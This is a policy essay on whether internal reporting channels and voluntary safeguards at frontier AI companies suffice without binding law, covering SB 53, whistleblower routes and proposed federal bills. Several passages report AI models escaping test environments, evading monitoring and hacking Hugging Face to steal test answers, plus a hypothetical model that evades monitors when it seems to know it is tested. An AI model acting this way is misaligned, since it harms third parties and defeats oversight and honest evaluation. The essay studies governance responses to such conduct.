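# Internal Reporting Channels and Dissent in AI Companies: Are Voluntary Safeguards Enough Without Binding Rules?

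## What insiders can see, and the safeguards AI companies have set up

Internal reporting channels let staff raise concerns inside their company, whether with a manager, a compliance officer, an anonymous hotline or the board of directors. Large companies commonly have them for reporting fraud and harassment. At frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, staff also use these channels to raise concerns that a model is dangerous or has been badly tested. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text of the law.

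Some of what staff say through these channels is dissent, meaning open disagreement with a company decision. A researcher who argues for delaying a release is dissenting, even if they don't think anyone has done wrong. Whistleblowing is disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Retaliation means dismissing, demoting, threatening or otherwise harming a person for reporting a concern. The law forbids retaliation only for some reports, depending on who made the report, what it concerned and who received it. Reports that qualify are called protected disclosures, and plain dissent often doesn't qualify.

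### Why staff often know first

Before a company releases a model, its staff train it, test it and often use it to write code or run experiments. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the term "internal deployment" for making a system available only inside the organisation that developed it. Unless the company shows them, outsiders cannot see the training run, the internal use of the model, the test logs or the arguments among staff about what the logs mean.

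OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which the company gave some staff a model trained to work on tasks for long stretches. As they used it, the model failed in ways that tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access. People outside the company could not have noticed these failures because they did not have the model.

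Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had, for example, escaped test environments or tried to get round monitoring. Many had not become public. The figure comes from unnamed sources and sounds somewhat more alarming than it should, because the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, some of them designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone. Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. These sources said that many employees no longer believed their companies could release the models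 safely.

The public can learn about incidents at AI companies well after they happen. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of model misbehaviour, the earliest of which dated from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Earlier that season, OpenAI had confirmed that AI agents filled a German wiki. Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known about the episode for weeks and kept quiet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

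Outsiders sometimes discover a problem with an AI model before insiders do, or at least disclose it first. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face published the news on July 16, and OpenAI followed five days later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Outsiders can observe a model's behaviour once it reaches their own computers. The case for listening to insiders is that they can see what happens before then, as well as evidence that never leaves the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used this reasoning in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) to call for much stronger whistleblower protection, so that the public could have some assurance about models it cannot inspect.

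An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish their risk assessments for models in internal use. The Legislature removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and companies now send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

### Who runs the safeguards, and who decides

Companies rely mainly on reporting channels, red-teaming and expert consultation to catch dangers at this stage.

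Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company itself receives safety concerns, reviews them and decides what to do. Its compliance team manages an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, and reviews safety concerns with subject experts. The team may pass a concern to senior leadership, to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or to the internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations on model risks.

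Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave before others do. Both staff and outsiders do it, and the company decides what access outsiders get and when. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists three weeks for METR with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and eight days for the biosecurity group SecureBio with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for evaluations, though companies supply the access.

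When an outside evaluator tests a company's models, the company sees the results first, and how much the public learns depends on the agreement between them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information, and they could not veto the final text. This arrangement gave METR more independence than it had before, but each company could still withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information, and could redact information about itself. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

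Expert consultation is a looser arrangement, in which the company asks academics, specialists or government agencies for advice on which dangers to look for and whether its precautions are adequate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a safety framework, a company's published statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under it, red-teaming and expert opinion count as evidence on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, but OpenAI decides by "holistic judgment" and outside experts have no vote. They contribute "as available and appropriate" to the written justification for accepting a risk.

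### One concern, from manager to press

In a hypothetical case, a researcher tests whether a new model can evade the software that monitors it, and she counts 14 successes in 200 runs. The summary for the people deciding on the release gives 2 in 188, because a colleague dropped twelve runs in which the model seemed to notice that it was being tested. The colleague argues that those runs reveal nothing about the model's ordinary behaviour. The researcher thinks they matter most and that the summary misreports the result. The reporting route she takes here follows OpenAI's policy of January 2026 and California law.

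She starts with her manager, as OpenAI's policy encourages. The company regards ordinary discussion as the best place for most safety concerns because judging them takes a lot of context. Her manager could correct the summary in an afternoon, but may sincerely side with the colleague, and the matter then looks like a settled technical disagreement. OpenAI asks staff in that position to consider whether the decision involved good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If it did, in the company's view, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. Many concerns will stop at this stage, some of them rightly.

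If she then goes to Compliance, the response depends heavily on how the company classifies her report. If the company treats it as alleged misconduct, such as an intentional breach of safety policy, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and normally gives her an update within 30 days. If the company treats it as an "AI Safety Concern", Compliance and subject experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with sufficient information. OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation". The standard suits her complaint fairly well, since a misreported result leaves decision-makers with insufficient information. But someone would have to go back to the 200 runs to check whether the result was misreported, and the policy does not require anyone to do that. The experts best able to check may also be close colleagues of the person who wrote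 the summary. The hotline's anonymity gives her little protection if only four or five people know about the twelve missing runs.

Compliance can take the concern to the board committee if it thinks this appropriate. SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer, meaning one with yearly revenue above $500 million, to share reports from its anonymous channel, and its responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The developer does not share a report with any officer or director it accuses. Testing periods of eight days or three weeks are much shorter than a quarter, so the directors may not read about her concern until after the release. If they read it in time, they can demand a new test, but the statute does not require them to.

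She can also report to the California Attorney General without telling her employer. SB 53 gives special protection to covered employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and her job probably qualifies. Her report must also rest on a ground the law recognises. One is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident of a listed kind, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. Twelve disputed test runs fall short of showing such a danger. Her better ground may be that the company has broken the statute, if its public report on the model includes the lower figure and this misleads readers about catastrophic risk. The company would answer that it made the statement reasonably and in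 good faith, which is a defence.

Even a report that meets these conditions can fail to lead to action by a regulator. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. After the Hugging Face breach, two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research studied the breach for six days, but according to Platformer, OpenAI gave them access voluntarily.

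The researcher could still go to the press, but OpenAI's policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and SB 53 does not name journalists as recipients of reports. European Union law protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, for instance when an earlier report has brought no appropriate action in time. A researcher who has signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids current or former employees to criticise the company, has a further reason to keep quiet. A journalist with long experience of whistleblowers wrote in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that they usually come to the media as a last resort, after an official channel has failed them. Publicity might embarrass the company into repeating the test. But of everyone the researcher could turn to, only the company's own managers and directors clearly have the power to order a new test or hold back the release.

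### Promises, duties and limits

Disputes over whether AI safety is "voluntary" tend to run together four arrangements that would help this researcher in very different ways.

| Arrangement | Example | What it gives the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| A company's promise | OpenAI's timetable for disclosing incidents | Something to hold the company to in argument |
| A promise that law makes enforceable | The safety framework that SB 53 obliges large frontier developers to publish and follow | A possible penalty if the company departs from its own text |
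| A legal duty to have a channel | The anonymous process that SB 53 obliges the same companies to provide | A hearing, and monthly updates on the company's response |
| A legal limit on what a company may build or release | The proposed federal Kill Switch Act | An outside authority that could stop the model |

OpenAI's timetable dates from September 2026. Any employee may flag a suspected incident, the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days, and employees can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers overrule them, Fried and Sabin reported. OpenAI called the step voluntary, and the company can change or drop this safeguard without breaking a law.

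Commitments in a company's safety framework used to be voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains to laboratory staff that California's SB 53 now binds a company to the commitments in its framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The company still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California law, and keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for practices that sometimes go further than the law requires. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be harder to enforce.

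The duty to provide a reporting channel covers how a company receives a warning, but not what it must do in response. A limit on building or releasing models would determine the required response to at least some dangers, but SB 53 contains no such limit. The Kill Switch Act would allow federal authorities to halt AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, and a separate bill would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

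Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, so the safeguards are no longer entirely voluntary. How a company responds to the reports remains largely its own choice. The dispute is over whether this is enough when an insider has sound evidence of a catastrophic risk and acting on it would mean losing revenue or the company's lead over a competitor. One position is that reporting channels, red-teaming and expert consultation make it likely that the company will act in time. The other is that the public needs a binding rule on what the company must do next, meaning a legal duty that a regulator or court can enforce.

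## The case for relying on the companies' own safeguards

Hardly anyone in the debate over AI law argues publicly that companies' own safeguards are enough. Even the trade groups that fought SB 1047, a California AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, accepted some role for government. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote in its veto request that "regulatory efforts to promote AI safety are critical", and *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called government regulation of AI important and appropriate. The groups objected to particular duties, such as guaranteeing a model's safety, accepting liability and being able to shut a model down. They wanted a national approach instead, and the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) offered its members' voluntary commitments to the White House as a sign of good faith. In practice these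 groups were defending a company's freedom to decide how it tests a model and what it does about the results.

OpenAI's position on regulation has shifted several times. In August 2025 it warned California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety" (OpenAI, 2025). It also opposed SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Later that year it lobbied New York's governor to bring a stricter bill into line with SB 53, the San Francisco Public Press reported. So did Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped to finance. In August 2026, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, saying it aimed to "raise the safety and security bar across the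 industry" (Fortune, 2026). A month later it backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would make the largest AI companies submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind.

At the same time, OpenAI was resisting a proposal in Massachusetts. The state Senate had voted to require independent reviews of the catastrophic risks of frontier models at least every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Anthropic called this the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. Google sided with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI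 Safety Bill*. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reported that the proposal was still before a committee of both chambers in early December and lapses if they do not agree by January 5.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored the state's AI safety law, sees a familiar pattern of technology companies "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. That may be too harsh on OpenAI, which has endorsed some real duties. Its record so far suggests that it will accept disclosure and an annual audit but objects to outside testing frequent enough to delay a release.

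### Expertise and speed

The people who train a model know more about it than anyone else. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who wrote that frontier developers have "the most holistic information" about their models' capabilities and risks (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Governments start with much less knowledge. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act failed to address foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots. A legislature that cannot inspect a system may well choose the wrong tests for it.

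But a company can understand a danger and still have reasons to play it down. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that the people who evaluate a model are often the people who built it, and that they have strong incentives to release it quickly. In its analysis of a July 2025 draft of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams.

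Defenders of the companies can reply that nobody else is ready to evaluate them. Commenters told Newsom's experts that the market for outside evaluation was immature and lacked agreed standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models. The first two problems are real, and no statute can fix them quickly. The companies largely cause the third because they decide who gets access, and a law could change that. The expertise argument is a good reason for companies to run most of the tests, but a much weaker reason for them to have the final say on what the results mean.

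Companies can also act faster than legislatures. When staff find a new way for a model to misbehave, a company can add a test for it the same week, while a legislature may need a year. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work in the US, compares the yearly audit that Illinois now requires to a car inspection, and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI worries that such frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people against the attacks legislators fear.

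A company can drop a voluntary safety test in a week. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it wrote that without a law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Market pressure may discourage this, because investors punish carelessness they can see. Schuett gives the example of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors cannot react to a test result that never leaves the company.

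The speed of AI development is an argument against some kinds of law, but not all. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, accepts that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, and concludes that mandatory transparency is the right place to start. SB 53 takes roughly this approach by letting companies write and revise the frameworks they publish.

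### Confidentiality and trade secrets

People may admit a mistake more readily if the admission will not become a headline, so a confidential channel can reveal problems while they are still small. Supporters of SB 53 used a version of this argument for requiring companies to provide anonymous channels. Staff could then report dangers "without the government needing to get involved", said the supporters, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)*. They added that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes. Schuett sees another reason to let staff report within the company, which is that some information is dangerous in itself, such as a reliable way to make a model help with a weapon.

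The same supporters thought staff might still fear dismissal and would need a route to the government if the internal one failed. A defender of company channels can accept that route and ask only that staff try the internal one first. But a report can stay confidential without going through the company. SB 53 exempts employees' reports to the Attorney General from California's public records law, so officials can read a warning without making it public.

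Companies worry more about how many people could take information outside the company. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed SB 53 unless the Legislature amended it. They doubted that the state's Office of Emergency Services could protect risk summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries, and warned that without "ironclad safeguards" the law could make people less safe. They also argued that existing law already protected whistleblowers, and that "catastrophic risk" was too subjective a basis for a report because researchers often disagree about what is risky.

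Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, shares part of this concern. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if the law protected too many people, the number who might use it unfairly against companies "goes really high". He said Encode wanted to protect the public but also took the labs' concern for their trade secrets seriously. The final law limits its special protection to covered employees.

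Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, disagrees. She believes the broadest possible scope best protects whistleblowers and the people AI affects. SB 53 protects reports to officials and within the company, but it gives no right to publish a model's code. More readers mean more chances of a leak, so Gandhi's caution has some basis. But it rests on a guess about how many insiders would abuse wider protection, and he gave no estimate.

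The claim that existing law was enough is weaker. Newsom's experts observed that a company could release a model against its own safety policy without breaking any law, and LawAI found that SB 53 significantly increased the number of safety issues staff can report to the authorities. The trade groups were right, though, that honest researchers disagree about risk. The colleague in the earlier example who left out the twelve runs may have meant no harm, and a law that treated every such dispute as wrongdoing would make ordinary research harder.

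### Early rules and the race with China

In 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called SB 1047's requirements premature. In the Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024), Todd O'Boyle of that trade group said that California was legislating on "science fiction fantasies". Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but feared that rules for only the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove as dangerous. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, describes a dilemma in which governments risk acting prematurely if they move early and acting too late if they wait for clear evidence.

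The Hugging Face breach has made it hard to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, but it also supports the worry about fixing the wrong test in law. SB 53 treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach did not meet that condition, and it happened less than a year after Newsom signed the law, so opponents of early rules could fairly say the definition was soon outdated. However, the July 2025 draft had also counted damage to money or property. The Legislature narrowed its definition of incidents in response to objections, so pressure for a weaker test is partly why the law contains the wrong one.

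US officials who reject a slowdown point instead to competition with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He thinks nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. In 2025, OpenAI asked how the US could have won the Space Race if state rules had hindered work on transistors.

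Most of the rules under discussion are far less restrictive than a pause. The Massachusetts reviews could not stop a model, and a duty to investigate a serious warning might take a few weeks. Bessent's supporters could answer that delays add up, and that a rule that never delayed anything would hardly be worth having. That is a fair point, and advocates of binding rules should acknowledge that they will sometimes cause delays.

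The same race weakens the case for voluntary safeguards because it also puts pressure on the company's own decision. If falling behind is intolerable for a country, it will also seem intolerable to a chief executive who receives a warning the week before a release. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint.

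### The best voluntary design

A fair test of the voluntary approach should use a good version of it. In such a version, a company would first publish its policies, so that staff and outsiders could see what it had promised, and then give someone inside the company the job of checking whether it kept those promises.

Schuett proposes that frontier AI developers set up an internal audit function, which banks and many listed companies already have. This team examines how well a company manages its risks and reports directly to the board of directors rather than to senior management. Schuett's reasoning is that most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is. When Schuett wrote, public information suggested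 that no frontier developer had such a team.

The auditors would look at how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company was following the intent of its safety framework or only meeting its formal requirements. Whistleblowers could also contact them. For the twelve missing runs, an auditor could pull the logs of all 200, ask who removed the twelve and why, and take the answer to the directors without going through the manager who sided with the colleague.

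Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors add friction and can delay a release by weeks or months, that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, and that few people know both auditing and AI. He therefore wants external auditors and independent red teams as well. The board also still has to act on what it hears. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them, and then had to resign after an outcry. Schuett says it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything. But the episode suggests that good information and formal authority may not be enough when staff and the public side with the chief executive.

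The last part of the design is sharing between companies, so that each can learn from the others' near misses. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose that developers report dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses to government, independent experts and one another. Only companies that contribute would receive other companies' reports, which gives each a reason to join, though a weaker one if it expects to have more bad news than its rivals. Commercially sensitive details of how a company trains its models would go only to government, which meets much of the trade-secret objection.

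Even Schuett, who offers the most detailed voluntary design in this debate, writes that "we should not rely on voluntary adoption." He expects that regulation will eventually be necessary, perhaps including a duty to have an internal audit team.

### What the case depends on

Much of the disagreement comes down to claims about how people and companies behave, and evidence can test them:

- Staff who see a danger report it internally, and fear of losing their jobs does not stop them.
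- The report reaches someone who can delay a release, early enough for a delay to matter.
- That person acts on sound evidence even when it costs the company revenue or its lead.
- Companies keep their safeguards when a competitor moves ahead with weaker ones.
- Public exposure or wider legal protection would silence more warnings, or leak more dangerous information, than it would bring to light.
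- Binding duties would slow American developers enough to change who leads, or would fix tests in law that do more harm than having none.

The first four claims must be true for company safeguards to work at all. The last two are about the drawbacks of binding rules, and could be true even if the safeguards often fail.

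## The case for binding rules on AI development

Supporters of binding rules can accept that developers should run most of the tests on their own models, but they object to letting a company judge warnings about its own product.

### The argument in five premises

In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. The company that receives a warning profits from ignoring it, and would bear only part of the harm if the warning proved right.
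2. The company can rewrite its promises about how it will respond.
3. Most of the people at risk are not party to those promises and cannot enforce them.
4. Nothing else, such as conscience, reputation or pressure from staff, reliably makes a company act on a sound warning when acting is expensive.
5. An outside body with the power to compel a response would prevent more harm than its own mistakes and delays would cause.

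Therefore, the law should give someone outside the company the power to compel a response.

A hypothetical example illustrates the conflict of interest. Suppose a warning implies a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, and heeding it would cost the company $2 billion in delay. The expected harm is $10 billion, five times the cost of the delay, so the delay is worthwhile. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Anthropic's valuation in June 2026 was about $900 billion, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. For a company of that size, the expected loss is at most $900 million, less than half the cost of the delay. If it considers only its own finances, it will release the model.

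The gap widens as the possible disaster gets larger, and insurance may not close it either. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The argument for binding rules is much weaker for ordinary faults, because customers can leave and courts can make the company pay for much of the damage.

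Companies can rewrite their voluntary promises, but they can be sued over misleading ones. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. But the risk of a lawsuit only holds a company to what it has already said. It can still promise less for its next model, and a cautious lawyer may well recommend keeping the promise vague.

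The attack on Hugging Face shows that an AI company's tests can harm outsiders. Hugging Face suffered from a test that OpenAI had designed, and California sued four months later. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the lawsuit on November 15, 2026, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, objecting that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment. The alleged signs were not necessarily warnings from staff.

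A defender of company safeguards could accept the first three premises and deny the fourth. OpenAI paused access to its long-horizon model in July 2026 after staff saw the model fail, and apparently no regulator forced the company to do so. Executives also live in the world they might endanger, and a calculation about company value leaves that out.

Advocates of binding rules can reply that a company's decision to pause when it has little to lose is poor evidence of what it will do when pausing would mean losing its lead over a competitor. Companies that try to slow down together also face legal risk. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that their public agreement to "pace the frontier" illegally restrains competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Companies would probably have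 a better defence if a statute required them to slow down.

Opponents of regulation in general are more likely to attack the fifth premise, which the conflict of interest does not support. A company with a bad incentive may still judge a warning better than a regulator who doesn't understand the model, so advocates also have to show that the regulator would be competent.

### Four kinds of rule, from weakest to strongest

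The weakest proposal is a duty to report incidents to the government, which California already has in a narrow form. An internal reporting channel takes a warning no further than the company's directors. A mandatory report gives officials the facts even if nobody inside complains, and officials who hear from several companies can notice a shared problem. But the report usually comes after something has gone wrong, so the researcher whose colleague dropped twelve test runs from a summary would have no incident to report.

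Outside audits can catch such a problem earlier. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license private auditors, and every frontier developer would have to hire one. The auditor would judge whether the company was following its own safety framework and whether its precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. According to Transformer, the draft did not require companies to follow the auditor's recommendations, though an aide to Trahan said the final bill would.

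Such an auditor could act without waiting for a complaint and, unlike an internal audit team, would not work for the company releasing the product. But the company would pay the auditor, so the auditor's independence would depend heavily on how strictly the government policed the licences.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the audit bill that OpenAI partly supports, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI, according to Restrepo (2026) in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia pushed to add rules on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in August in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

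A rule requiring a regulator's approval before release goes further than an audit because the company could no longer choose the release date alone. At present, a company can release a model while a warning is still unanswered, but under an approval rule the warning could hold up the release. In its June 2026 policy blueprint, OpenAI supports mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models but says the evaluators should not be able to "approve or block deployments".

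The federal government has moved some way towards binding rules. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) had called the administration's unpublished framework a "de facto" licensing system.

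In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. According to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would also owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. The senators had not published the bill's text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

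The main reason to require approval before training is that approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from models under test. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their Ban Superintelligence Act would also make laboratories get permits from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence for work on "advanced" AI. In *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) reported in November that the department would set the threshold and have complete access to the laboratories' data centres, and that the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison. Because there is no model to test before training, the department would have to judge the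 company's plans for containing and monitoring the model.

The strongest proposal would let the government halt a project already under way. The bipartisan Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Officials could then act on a late warning even if everyone senior in the company disagreed with it. But they would first have to learn of the danger through incident reports, audits or whistleblowers. The power could also give managers a reason to keep warnings out of writing, because a written warning might lead to a shutdown.

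### From the White House Accord to the November lawsuit

None of these bills was law by early December 2026, and the White House had relied mainly on promises. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It provides for companies to commission outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timeline or sanction, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary may understate the Accord's significance, since the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super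 Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Democrats then won control of Congress in the November elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI development at the top of their agenda. On November 5, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that even the Chamber of Progress, which had opposed SB 1047, had asked the new Congress to set such standards.

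A week later, on November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court without waiting for Congress to act. The plaintiffs, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

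The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. Much of the complaint's opening consists of the executives' own warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm. The Irreplaceable Education Fund adds that it had to move resources from other work to deal with AI risks. It probably makes this claim because private plaintiffs under this law must show a loss of their own. No court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared the next day.

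The executives' statements are good evidence that the companies know about the danger, but much weaker evidence that building a more capable model is unlawful, which the court would have to find. An injunction would also bind only these five developers, and a judge without technical staff would have to decide whether a new model was "more capable" than an old one. A regulator with the power to halt projects would be better placed to do this, but the plaintiffs don't have one to turn to.

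### Whether regulators are up to the job

The expertise objection applies most strongly to detailed rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes specific rules, such as a requirement to follow a particular test protocol, from high-level principles, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure. The law can make either binding. Specific rules are easier and less expensive to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they encourage box-ticking and go out of date sooner than principles do.

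Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently building up regulators' capacity. They thought the approach should probably rely more on rules over time. Because they assumed that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise, they proposed that developers devise safety practices and regulators judge whether those practices are adequate. They thought regulators would be better at judging practices than at writing detailed rules. The Senate's duty of care fits this advice fairly well, while the Massachusetts proposal is closer to a specific rule.

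This answers much of the objection. A regulator can know less about the twelve missing runs than the people who ran them, as long as it knows enough to recognise that they matter and has the power to make someone explain them. That still takes skilled staff, and the Great American AI Act would give the federal center only $100 million a year to oversee companies worth hundreds of billions.

A regulator could also end up serving the companies it oversees. Transformer reported in June that ten Trump administration officials might hold up to $43.8 million in SpaceX or xAI stock, and that senior officials had discussed taking government stakes in major AI companies. A government that owned part of a developer would profit from its releases and so have the same conflict of interest as the company. Election money comes from more than one side, as Leading the Future and Public First, an Anthropic-backed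 group that favours more safety regulation, both planned to support the same Oklahoma congressman.

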